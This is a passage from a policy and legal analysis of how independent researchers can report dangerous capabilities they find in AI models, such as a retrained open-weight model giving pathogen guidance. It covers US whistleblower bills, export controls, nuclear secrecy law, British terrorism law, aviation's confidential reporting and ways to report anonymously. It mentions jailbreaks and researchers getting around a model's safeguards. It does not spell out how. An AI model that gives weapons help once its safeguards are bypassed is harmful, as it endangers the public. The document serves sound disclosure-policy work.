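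The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work. The developer doesn't pay the student, but the university might, for example if the student works as a research assistant. Nothing in the definitions requires the danger to come from the employer's own AI. The bill could therefore stop a university from dismissing a student who had reported somebody else's model, but it would not stop the developer from suing the student.

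To be protected, the student would also need a reasonable belief that somebody had failed to respond to the danger, because a dangerous capability is not in itself a violation under the bill. That is easier to show after telling the developer and getting no answer. The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", but by that it means a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or similar means, which hardly applies to a model whose weights anyone can download.

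The bill was still a proposal in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered an amendment that would add nearly identical protections to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as a must-pass law. Sayidali and colleagues considered this amendment the proposal's best chance.

### The shield for sharing cyber threat data

People who share data about cyberattacks already have the sort of immunity a finder might want. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private entity for sharing a "cyber threat indicator" in accordance with the act (U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*, 2024). An indicator can be information about an attack, a security weakness or a way of defeating a security control. The act defines a private entity to include any person, so the protection doesn't depend on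 working for the company concerned.

However, the U.S. Code authorizes this sharing only for "a cybersecurity purpose", which roughly means protecting computer systems and the information in them. A warning that a model can help make a pathogen has a different purpose. A jailbreak report comes closer to qualifying, since a jailbreak defeats a control. But the controls the act covers protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a chatbot can give weapons advice without compromising any of these. The protection also covers only the sharing, so it wouldn't excuse illegal testing that produced the information.

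Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there was a good argument that the law's existing definitions covered much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to update them, for example to address distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. That change would help companies protect their models from theft, but a finder worried about what a model can do would need a different amendment.

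The act could also lapse. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension lasts until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

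Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in information sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. If he is right, established participants can tolerate temporary legal protection because they already have lawyers and routines. Independent finders are more like the newcomers, and protection that might lapse in a few weeks would give them little confidence.

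### Testing open-weight models

Someone who tests an open-weight model avoids many of these problems. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because they could test them locally without losing an account. The CFAA is less of a concern because the tester is using a computer with its owner's permission. Section 1201 probably isn't a serious obstacle either, because ordinary retraining of published weights doesn't appear to bypass a lock on access to them.

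The main contract is the model's license, and licenses vary widely. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets people modify the model and use it for any purpose. If the student retrained that model, OpenAI would have little basis for a claim under the license. Meta's license for Llama 2 came with a policy against using the model to develop weapons, among other things. Testing whether the model could help with a pathogen might arguably break that policy, even if the tester wanted to prevent misuse.

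If a developer ended the license, the student would still have the file but might infringe copyright by continuing to use it. Longpre and colleagues noted that companies could revoke access even to open models such as Llama 2. Suing a student who had reported responsibly would bring a developer bad publicity and probably very little money. Still, a legal threat could be enough to persuade a university to stop the project, so a promise not to sue would be useful.

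A finder who works with open weights may still need accounts with other companies. Large models need expensive hardware, and a student who rents it from a cloud company must follow that company's rules or risk losing access. A finder who uploads the altered model so that others can check the result must also follow the hosting platform's terms.

The contract and hacking risks are fairly small for a careful student with a permissive license and a university computer. Secrecy and export offenses are a more serious risk. They can apply to weapons information wherever the model runs, and no developer can waive them.

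## Weapons-information law: when finding or reporting may itself be an offense

US law treats weapons information differently depending on the weapon. Nuclear weapon design information can be secret from the moment somebody works it out. Facts about pathogens usually aren't secret, but showing them to a foreign colleague may count as an export. Other criminal laws apply mainly to people who make weapons or knowingly help others make them. The doctoral student's pathogen finding raises mostly the export question, but a student who had tested the same model on bomb physics would have to consider secrecy first.

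### Restricted Data

Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an exception for Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that such information is secret from its creation, even if a private person derives it independently. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. US law has no equivalent for biology.

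Working out a nuclear secret is not in itself a crime. The main offense under the Atomic Energy Act is communicating Restricted Data, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. Someone who intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who has only "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law, including by publishing.

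In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. Much like a modern finder, he wanted to show that if an ordinary physics student could do it, the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips never faced charges, and he later co-wrote a book about the experience.

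Three years later the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. Government lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it contained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine then ran the article. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was lawful.

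The government's argument about combining public facts applies well to language models, because their most worrying answers may be those that assemble scattered public information into a method.

### Whether weights can be "born secret"

Zhang and Henderson argue that the doctrine could apply to a model itself. If training has embedded nuclear weapons information in the weights, and the public can retrieve it, the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment of training. They distinguish this from a closed model whose company can filter the answers, where perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

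If they are right, everyone who has downloaded such a model holds Restricted Data, and the platform that hosts it is distributing a nuclear secret. A finder who uploaded an altered copy so that others could check the result would also be distributing one.

The legal support for this is thin. In *The Progressive*, a single trial judge issued a preliminary order, and Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it binds no other court. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought it somewhat unlikely that the government would use the act to license AI models without new legislation. They expected possible free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, including to the act itself.

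The act also concerns data, and a model's weights are an unusual kind of data. If a model has memorized a weapon design and can recite it, it is fairly natural to call the weights a record of the design. If it can only reason its way to the design when asked the right questions, it is more like a physicist, whose brain is not considered a classified document. Zhang and Henderson's account fits the first kind of model better. They treat systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research as a separate problem.

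The main disagreement is about intent. Bullock and colleagues thought it might be hard to prove in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the United States. Zhang and Henderson reply that Judge Warren seems to have taken the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm. On that reading, a developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would struggle to plead ignorance. But Warren was deciding whether to delay one article, which he could read, while a prosecutor would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt about what a developer expected strangers to do with its model's weights.

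The intent requirement protects a finder well when they report privately to the US government. Someone who warns the Energy Department that a model gives alarming answers about bomb design has no reason to believe that officials there will use the warning to injure the country. Publishing the answers would be much riskier, and so would sending them abroad, since the act refers to an advantage for "any foreign nation" and makes no exception for allies.

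A researcher who gets nuclear weapons information from a model also usually can't verify it, because only people with access to the classified information can tell whether the model's answer is right, and they generally won't confirm it. The researcher therefore can't establish how serious the finding is, and has little to gain from pressing the model for more. Zhang and Henderson observe that a few large companies may be able to settle such questions in private conversations with officials, but that smaller developers need a clear process. Independent researchers need such a process even more than smaller developers do.

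### What the export rules cover

Export control applies to many more findings than nuclear secrecy does. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe two sets of rules that a test for biological weapons capabilities can trigger:

- The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. They control proprietary information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin.
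- The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology. They control biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military purposes, along with the technical data needed to make them.

Both sets of rules depend on what the information is, regardless of whether a person or a model produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that the State Department's rules would probably control, in at least one category of military equipment. The institute didn't build anything to check whether the information was accurate. If the result is right, people may be receiving controlled information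 from chatbots without knowing it.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" under *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the dual-use controls. Describing such technology to a Canadian in Manhattan, for example, counts as an export to Canada. Green card holders and some others with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

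For everyone else, Commerce looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while State also counts every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Commerce would treat a British scientist who used to be an Iranian citizen as British, but State would also treat the scientist as Iranian.

According to Just Security, civil liability is strict, so the government can fine someone who broke the rules by accident. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, so a careful researcher who misjudges a hard case has more reason to worry about a fine than about prison.

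### The student and a British co-author

Suppose the student is an American at an American university and is writing a paper on the altered model with a colleague in Britain.

If the student runs the test alone on a university computer, no foreign person receives anything, so there is no export. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricts conduct. It forbids "U.S. persons" to perform, without a license, any service that they know "may assist or benefit" certain weapons programs, and for biological weapons the ban applies anywhere in the world. Anyone in the United States counts as a U.S. person under this rule, so a foreign student there would be covered too. An older version, which LegalFix reproduces, applied only if the person knew that the work "will directly assist" in making or using the weapons.

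Read literally, "may assist" is broad enough to worry someone who has persuaded a model to explain how to modify a pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues say that good-faith testing should not count, because evaluating a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, but they add that the bureau has never said so. Their reading seems right, since a student who tests a model alone and stores the answers securely isn't performing a service for anyone who wants a weapon.

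**Sharing the output.** The student wants to send the model's answer to the co-author, who knows more about virology. Britain belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Commerce requires no license to send many kinds of biological technology to those members, so the student can probably send the answer if it concerns an ordinary pathogen.

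The State Department is stricter. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. If the model had described how to adapt a pathogen for military use, the student would need the department's authorization to consult a foreign expert, which can take a month or more. The more dangerous the answer, the more the student needs an expert opinion and the harder it is to get one legally from abroad. This problem isn't rare, since research teams often span borders, as with the *Science* study on DNA screening, which had authors in three countries.

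The student may also be unable to tell which department's rules apply. According to Just Security, classifying a piece of technical information usually takes hours of expert work. Many universities have an export control officer who can help, but that person would need at least a careful description of the output.

Instead of sending a transcript, the student could let the co-author use the altered model over the internet. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if the underlying technology or source code isn't transferred. It took a different position in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order behind Anthropic's 18-day shutdown was an export-control letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees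 in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown adds a detail missing from the accounts by Hersman and by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It cites public reporting that an American company had told senior officials about a way researchers had found around the models' safeguards. The finding therefore seems to have reached the government through a company with high-level contacts, and it isn't clear whether the researchers wanted that.

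The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country. It also points to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Commerce withdrew the letter at the end of June, and the withdrawal notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, specifically mentions deemed exports.

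The letter applied only to Anthropic, but if Commerce used the same reasoning again, giving a British co-author a login could count as an export.

**Writing to a US agency.** An American who sends a report to an American official in the United States isn't exporting anything, however sensitive the contents. The researcher could therefore send the whole transcript to an FBI weapons of mass destruction coordinator without either department's permission.

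Reports that go through a coordinator are harder to judge because the coordinator may forward them. When the CERT Coordination Center handled the two jailbreaks in 2025, it notified DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. That was harmless because neither notice contained a method for producing a pathogen. If the student's report contained such a method, forwarding it to DeepSeek would be an export to China, which is not in the Australia Group, and would probably need a license from the Commerce Department. The State Department generally refuses to license exports of military technology to China.

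The same applies if the student writes to a Chinese developer directly. Sending the developer a detailed weapons finding about a Chinese open-weight model could be the one option that clearly breaks the law, even though telling the developer first is standard practice in software. The student could still tell the company that its model gives dangerous answers about a certain class of pathogen, without including the answers.

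**Writing to an international coordinator.** The Commerce Department's License Exception GOV covers some foreign government agencies and international organizations that work with the United States or an ally on biodefense or on preventing the spread of weapons. The recipient must use the information for official, noncommercial purposes. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute might qualify, though the exception may not be needed for ordinary pathogens because Britain belongs to the Australia Group. A private nonprofit in Geneva would not qualify, though Switzerland also belongs to the Australia Group. If the report went to an international organization with staff from many countries, the student would have to consider who would read it.

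The State Department would still require authorization for information about a military agent. Both departments can approve repeated transfers to named foreign recipients for several years. An American coordinator could arrange this in advance with partners abroad, but a student with one urgent report could not. For an individual, the easiest legal way to inform a foreign government is probably to give the details to an American agency and let it share them.

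### Publishing compared with reporting in confidence

Commerce's rules do not apply to information that is already public. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), treats unclassified technology as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers" if the author intends to make it public once a journal accepts it.

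The rules seem to be more lenient toward a finder who publishes everything than toward one who tells a few people in confidence. In the student's case, if the two authors plan to publish everything, including the model's answer, they can exchange drafts without worrying about Commerce's rules. But if they decide to leave the answer out, as they should, the exclusion no longer clearly covers it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that companies' confidential test results generally don't qualify for the exclusion either.

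Secrecy agreements may make this worse. The University of California warns its researchers that even fundamental research may require a license if the project involves an NDA covering controlled information. The same reasoning might apply to a coordinator's embargo, since it is also a promise not to publish for a while.

The inference that finders are better off publishing is nevertheless weak. It doesn't apply to a report to a US agency, because such a report isn't an export. It also matters little for a first report to anyone else, because the model's name, the type of risk and a rough description of the test are enough for a recipient to decide whether to ask for more. The problem arises only when a finder wants to give a foreign recipient controlled details that would otherwise require a license.

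Another exclusion may cover some of those cases. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023), under *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts research results that are "intended to be published". Results meet this test to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them. A student who has signed nothing is free to publish, and arguably remains so after prudently holding back one part, but the regulation's wording doesn't settle this.

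Publication does not remove every risk either. The State Department's exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower and depends on particular channels, such as libraries, bookstores and university research that is ordinarily published. In a 2015 proposal, the department took the position that a person needs its approval to put controlled technical data into the public domain for the first time. Courts have not clearly settled whether that requirement is constitutional. Someone who posted instructions for a military agent to avoid a violation might commit that violation by posting them.

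Just Security rejects the argument that anything a chatbot can produce is already public, because an answer written for one user has not gone to the public at large. The article doesn't address open-weight models. The argument is somewhat stronger for them, since anyone can download the same file and ask the same question, but it doesn't help the student, because there is only one copy of the altered model.

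### Criminal laws on weapons and instructions

The American laws against biological and chemical weapons mainly cover the weapons themselves. As Bullock and colleagues summarize them, one prohibits knowingly attempting to develop, produce or possess biological agents for use as weapons, and the other prohibits knowingly assisting in the development, production or possession of chemical weapons. A student who only has a model's instructions in a text file has no agent and is not helping anyone make one. This could change if the student tried the instructions in a laboratory. The biological weapons law also prohibits possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose does not justify.

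A separate federal law, section 842(p) of the criminal code, forbids teaching or distributing information about how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction if the person sharing it intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. A report to a defender meets neither condition. Even a reckless public post would probably fall outside the law, since it isn't enough that some unknown reader might misuse the information.

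British law is much stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect, record, possess or view online information of a kind likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a terrorist purpose. The co-author in Britain could commit this offense just by saving the student's transcript.

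The law allows a defense of reasonable excuse, which since 2019 has explicitly included academic research and journalism. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. The co-author, who works at a university, should therefore be fairly safe. A British hobbyist who found the same thing would have to argue that testing a model to report it was a reasonable excuse. That argument should succeed, but the hobbyist might have to make it after being arrested. Britain's own export controls could also apply to technical details in the co-author's replies.

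Bloomfield and colleagues say researchers might fear jail under American export rules, but they cite no case in which prosecutors charged someone for testing an AI model in good faith.

### Proposed exemptions

Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to begin by issuing guidance. In it, the departments would confirm that genuine biosecurity testing is in the national interest, explain which licenses evaluators should use, set deadlines for urgent applications, and state explicitly that testing needs no license under the rule on assisting weapons work. That last statement would help the student most, and Commerce could make it without changing any regulation.

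Bloomfield and colleagues also propose new exceptions that would let approved organizations test models with foreign specialists without seeking a license each time. The conditions might include limiting foreign participants to those from low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping records for government inspection, and passing regular audits. They would extend the same treatment to chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, which companies usually do at the same time. These conditions are reasonable for a large developer or a professional testing firm, but independent finders could hardly meet them, and usually don't know they need an exception until the model has already given the answer.

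OpenAI made a similar request in a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked for general authorizations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work on CBRN risks, or confirmation that companies didn't need them. This would let US companies do essential testing "with vetted personnel" without a long licensing process. Lehane didn't request the same for outsiders. If the government granted the request as written, OpenAI's staff could discuss a dangerous answer with a British expert, while the student who first obtained it might still need a license to do so.

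Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, the developer may be responsible for the export, which is a reason to test carefully before release. A broad exemption for companies could weaken that incentive if it covered releasing a model as well as testing it. An exemption for reports wouldn't have this drawback, because a finder who reports a problem has no product to release.

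Neither department appears to have issued the guidance or created the exceptions by late November 2026, though Commerce took other action on AI. After the June letter to Anthropic, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. In November the bureau issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a long rule on chips and on foreign companies that rent computing power. The rule also repealed the Biden administration's unenforced controls on model weights, but its summary mentions no exception for safety testing. A university that needs an answer sooner can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion on a particular case, but it would have to describe the finding in its request.

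## Experience from older reporting systems: anonymity and immunity

Export and weapons laws give the doctoral student a reason to report without giving a name. But the recipient will have questions and may not take a nameless warning seriously. An anonymous reporter never tells the recipient who they are. A pseudonymous reporter uses one invented name throughout, so the recipient can tell which messages come from the same person. A confidential reporter gives a real name and relies on the recipient to keep it secret. US aviation has combined confidentiality with limited immunity for fifty years.

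### A third party for pilots

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

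The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. Pilots had an obvious reason to avoid it, since the FAA could fine them or suspend their certificates for the mistakes they described. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency handed the reports to NASA because this would protect reporters' identities and so bring in more information. NASA studies aviation but doesn't discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with FAA funding, and handles a report roughly as follows:

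1. The reporter describes the event on a form that has a separate strip for a name, address and telephone number.
2. Two specialists screen the report within three days for anything that needs an urgent alert, according to Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*.
3. An analyst may contact the reporter with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it, without keeping a copy.
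5. Analysts delete other details that could identify the people or companies involved, and make dates and times less exact.
6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps the reporter's name confidential until NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies them. After that the report is anonymous, and NASA has no name to give the FAA or a court. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

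The FAA also promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
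4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is this proof, so the reporter holds the only record connecting them to the report. But neither the immunity nor the confidentiality covers crimes and accidents. NASA forwards reports of these to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name still on them.

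NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Airlines forward most of the reports from their own systems. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a request to renew the program's paperwork approval, NASA expected them to forward 107,100 of about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Processing the aviation reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 each. A sister system for railroads costs about the same but is expected to receive only 4,000 reports, or roughly $750 each. A new AI channel would probably resemble the railroad system, with few reports and a fixed need for expensive specialists.

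### What an AI channel could copy from aviation

Like ASRS, an AI channel could easily have a recipient with no power to punish and a rule against keeping names. Immunity is much harder to copy. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them, but the student faces risks from the Commerce and State Departments, prosecutors and perhaps a developer, and no single agency can make promises for all of them.

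The FAA's conditions would also exclude many finders, because someone who retrains a model and questions it about pathogens does so deliberately, whereas a pilot who strays into restricted airspace has usually made a mistake. The student might come across the first alarming answer by accident, but would have to test the model on purpose to confirm it. A 10-day deadline would encourage quick reporting, but might also lead people to submit unchecked claims.

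The exclusion of crimes is a bigger problem, since some finders could be committing crimes under export law or British terrorism law. An AI channel that copied NASA's rule might have to send the authorities the names of the finders who most needed confidentiality. A narrower exception, for reporters who appear to be planning an attack, would make more sense.

Reports about weapons would also be harder to publish safely. NASA can remove an airline's name from a report and the report can still teach other pilots something, but a defender can do little with a warning that doesn't name the model. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a similar difficulty within aviation. After September 11, 2001, ASRS received more and more reports about security incidents. A study found that these reports were extremely sensitive and needed different methods of analysis,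 so NASA proposed a separate system with stronger protections. A finding about a pathogen seems closer to those reports than to a report of a confusing runway sign.

Connell also describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the aviation model for its hospitals. The department could rely on a law that protects such data from legal discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. An AI channel would need similar protection for any reports it kept, since a developer that could not identify a finder might sue to get the report.

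Staffing could be difficult too. NASA employs active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics, as ASRS specialists, but doesn't let its analysts hold jobs with airlines or the FAA. Many of the people best able to judge an AI model's biology capabilities work for developers or advise them, so an equally strict rule might leave an AI channel with few candidates.

### Anonymous reports to federal agencies

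The US government has a more recent precedent for technical reports from outsiders. In September 2020 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which requires civilian agencies to publish a policy telling outsiders how to report security weaknesses in their websites and other internet-accessible systems (CISA 2020). *Improving Vulnerability Identification, Management, and Remediation* (Vought 2020), a memo the White House budget director issued the same day, gave agencies 180 days to publish these vulnerability disclosure policies. Agencies must also make each report available to the people responsible for the affected system within 48 hours.

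CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* says agencies "must not require" any personal information from reporters, though they may invite them to leave contact details. Reporters who leave details get an acknowledgment within three business days. The template also commits the agency not to share a reporter's name without permission and not to pursue legal action against researchers for work done in a good-faith effort to follow the policy.

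In July 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued advice for software companies. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) cites the 2020 directive as a current requirement, but it only asks companies to "consider" accepting anonymous reports. It also advises them to accept reports from people of any age or nationality and to avoid blanket NDAs.

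These policies work because an agency controls its own website. It can authorize the testing, check the weakness itself and repair it, so it has little need for the reporter's name. It has no such control over a model that somebody else released. The template excludes weaknesses in products that an agency buys, which should be reported to the vendor. The directive therefore gives the student no protection, but it shows that federal agencies can accept anonymous technical reports and promise in advance not to pursue the people who send them.

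### The FBI and amateur biologists

The FBI has tried to build trust with people before they have anything to report. Its local weapons of mass destruction coordinators approach universities, companies and amateur biologists, many of whom work in shared community laboratories. Edward You, who worked on the program at FBI headquarters, said in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that he wanted these people to know "a specific individual in the FBI" who understood their work. The FBI page *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, archived in 2017, called the approach "setting tripwires".

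Amateurs might reasonably wonder whether a tripwire was meant to catch other people or them. When the wife of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, died in 2004, the police who responded noticed the laboratory equipment he used in his artwork. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors eventually charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained harmless bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

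In *DIYbio and the “New FBI”*, Scroggins recalls a three-day meeting with amateur biologists in Walnut Creek, California, in 2012, where several agents said that they worked for the "new FBI" and not the "old FBI". This suggests the agents knew that the biologists might not trust the FBI.

Megan Palmer, a biosecurity scholar at Stanford, asked the FBI about its interest in biotechnology and found it increasingly willing to talk, according to CISAC's *Collaborating on biotech policy*. But she thought the real test would be a "triggering event", such as a suspected attack or agents prying too far into biologists' lives. A report from the student could be such an event, since an agent might treat it as help or as a lead.

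This kind of outreach depends on people giving their names, and it works best in places where they gather. An agent can visit a community laboratory, but people who retrain models may work alone at home, often outside the United States. The student had no plan to study weapons, so had no reason to meet a coordinator beforehand. Coordinators could still visit university AI groups and conferences at little cost, which would give finders willing to identify themselves somebody to call.

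### Overload at the CyberTipline

A channel can also fail because it receives too many reports. US law requires online platforms to report the child sexual abuse material they discover to the CyberTipline, which is run by NCMEC, the national clearinghouse. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, after it began letting companies combine related reports. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police were struggling with the volume. Many reports lacked useful detail, and officers often couldn't tell which of two similar reports would lead them to a child in danger.

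O'Brien and colleagues cite this experience to warn that companies afraid of liability could swamp an AI coordinator with reports. The warning applies mainly to companies with a legal duty to report, which independent finders don't have. But volunteers could also overload the coordinator. Anyone can now have a chatbot write a convincing report in minutes, and people who don't know biology may mistake an ordinary textbook answer for a dangerous one.

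An AI channel could also become overloaded at a far lower volume. Software can recognize a copy of a known abuse image, but somebody with rare expertise has to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen adds any risk. If a specialist needs two working days to check each claim, 500 reports a year would occupy more than four specialists full time. CISA's template asks people not to send large numbers of poor reports, but an agency can't enforce this against people who report anonymously.

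### Asking an unknown reporter questions

In his 2020 memo Vought suggested that agencies could receive reports through a website on Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses, or through SecureDrop, a system that newspapers use to receive leaks. He warned that this might prevent agencies from giving feedback. That seems too pessimistic about SecureDrop, which lets staff reply. Its mailbox works in four steps:

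1. The site gives the reporter a long random codename.
2. The reporter submits the report, and the staff see it without a name.
3. The staff leave questions in the mailbox.
4. The reporter logs in later with the codename to read and answer them.

The EU AI Office's whistleblower channel has a similar inbox. The main drawback is that the staff can't alert reporters, who have to remember to check for messages. If a reporter loses the codename or becomes too frightened to return, the staff can't reach them again. The first message should therefore contain enough for the staff to begin work, and it would help if the staff told reporters when to check for questions.

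An anonymous reporter also gives up credit, and has no easy way to prove later that they acted responsibly. Aviation's stamped paper strip solves this. A digital channel could use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can practically turn back into the text. The student would write a sentence containing their name and a long random number, hash it, and include the resulting string in the report. Without the random number, the recipient could try the names of likely researchers until one matched. If the student later wanted credit, or had to show a court when they had reported, they could reveal the sentence, and anyone could check that it produced the same string.

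### What gives a reporter away

A report can identify its author even if it leaves out their name. Documents often store their author's name, and photographs may store a location. A training log can include a username in a folder path, and a screenshot can show an account or a time zone. A researcher could avoid most of these traces by retyping the essential facts as plain text.

Someone who tests a closed model also risks being identified if they quote a prompt exactly, because the company may be able to match it to an account in its records. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record with the developer. The hosting platform may have a record of who downloaded the model, but gpt-oss-120b has millions of downloads a month, so that would hardly narrow the search.

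Tor hides the reporter's IP address from the recipient, but the operator of the reporter's network can still detect that someone is using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student emailed bomb threats through Tor. Investigators identified him after university records showed that he had used Tor on the campus wireless network shortly before the emails arrived. The same method would work against a well-meaning finder who reported from a campus where few people used Tor.

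Writing style can also reveal who wrote a report. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan, now a FLARE-AI adviser, and his colleagues tested software that identified the author of an unlabeled text from among 100,000 bloggers about a fifth of the time. A doctoral student's published papers and public posts make this kind of comparison easy, and language models have probably made it easier. Short answers in fixed fields reveal less style than a long account. The student could also have a language model rewrite the report, but running the model on their own computer would be safer, since using a commercial chatbot would give another company a copy.

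A report's subject may identify the reporter even if the text does not. For example, only a few groups may have retrained a particular model on a particular kind of biological data. If the reporter then publishes a paper on the same experiment, anyone who has read the report can guess who sent it.

### Lawyers and other intermediaries

A lawyer can send a report on a client's behalf, relay questions and answers, and try to get assurances before the client gives a name. In the United States, legal privilege generally protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice. But courts don't always treat the client's identity as privileged, so the student should ask about this before the lawyer contacts anyone. Lawyers are expensive, and few know both export control and machine learning. The student could get advice from a law school clinic or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital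 rights group that has long helped security researchers.

A supervisor or a university's biosafety office could also pass on a report, and might judge it better. But the university has its own interests and may decide to stop the research. CERT/CC already acts as an intermediary for software flaws and accepts pseudonyms. With any of these, the student has to trust that the intermediary will try to keep their name secret and that it can do so under a court order. NASA avoids the court-order problem by not keeping names, but a lawyer who has to relay questions for months can't do that.

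### Checking a claim without knowing who made it

Recipients often use a reporter's identity as a quick way to judge a report, because a known virologist is more likely than a stranger to be right about a virus. But knowing who the reporter is doesn't prove the finding, and Anthropic said it could not verify even the results of GAO, the federal auditor.

With an open-weight model, the staff can check a claim without knowing who made it. They could:

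1. confirm that they have exactly the same version of the model as the reporter;
2. ask the original model and several others the same questions, to see whether the ability is new;
3. repeat the retraining from the reporter's description and test the result;
4. give the answers to specialists who don't know which model wrote them.

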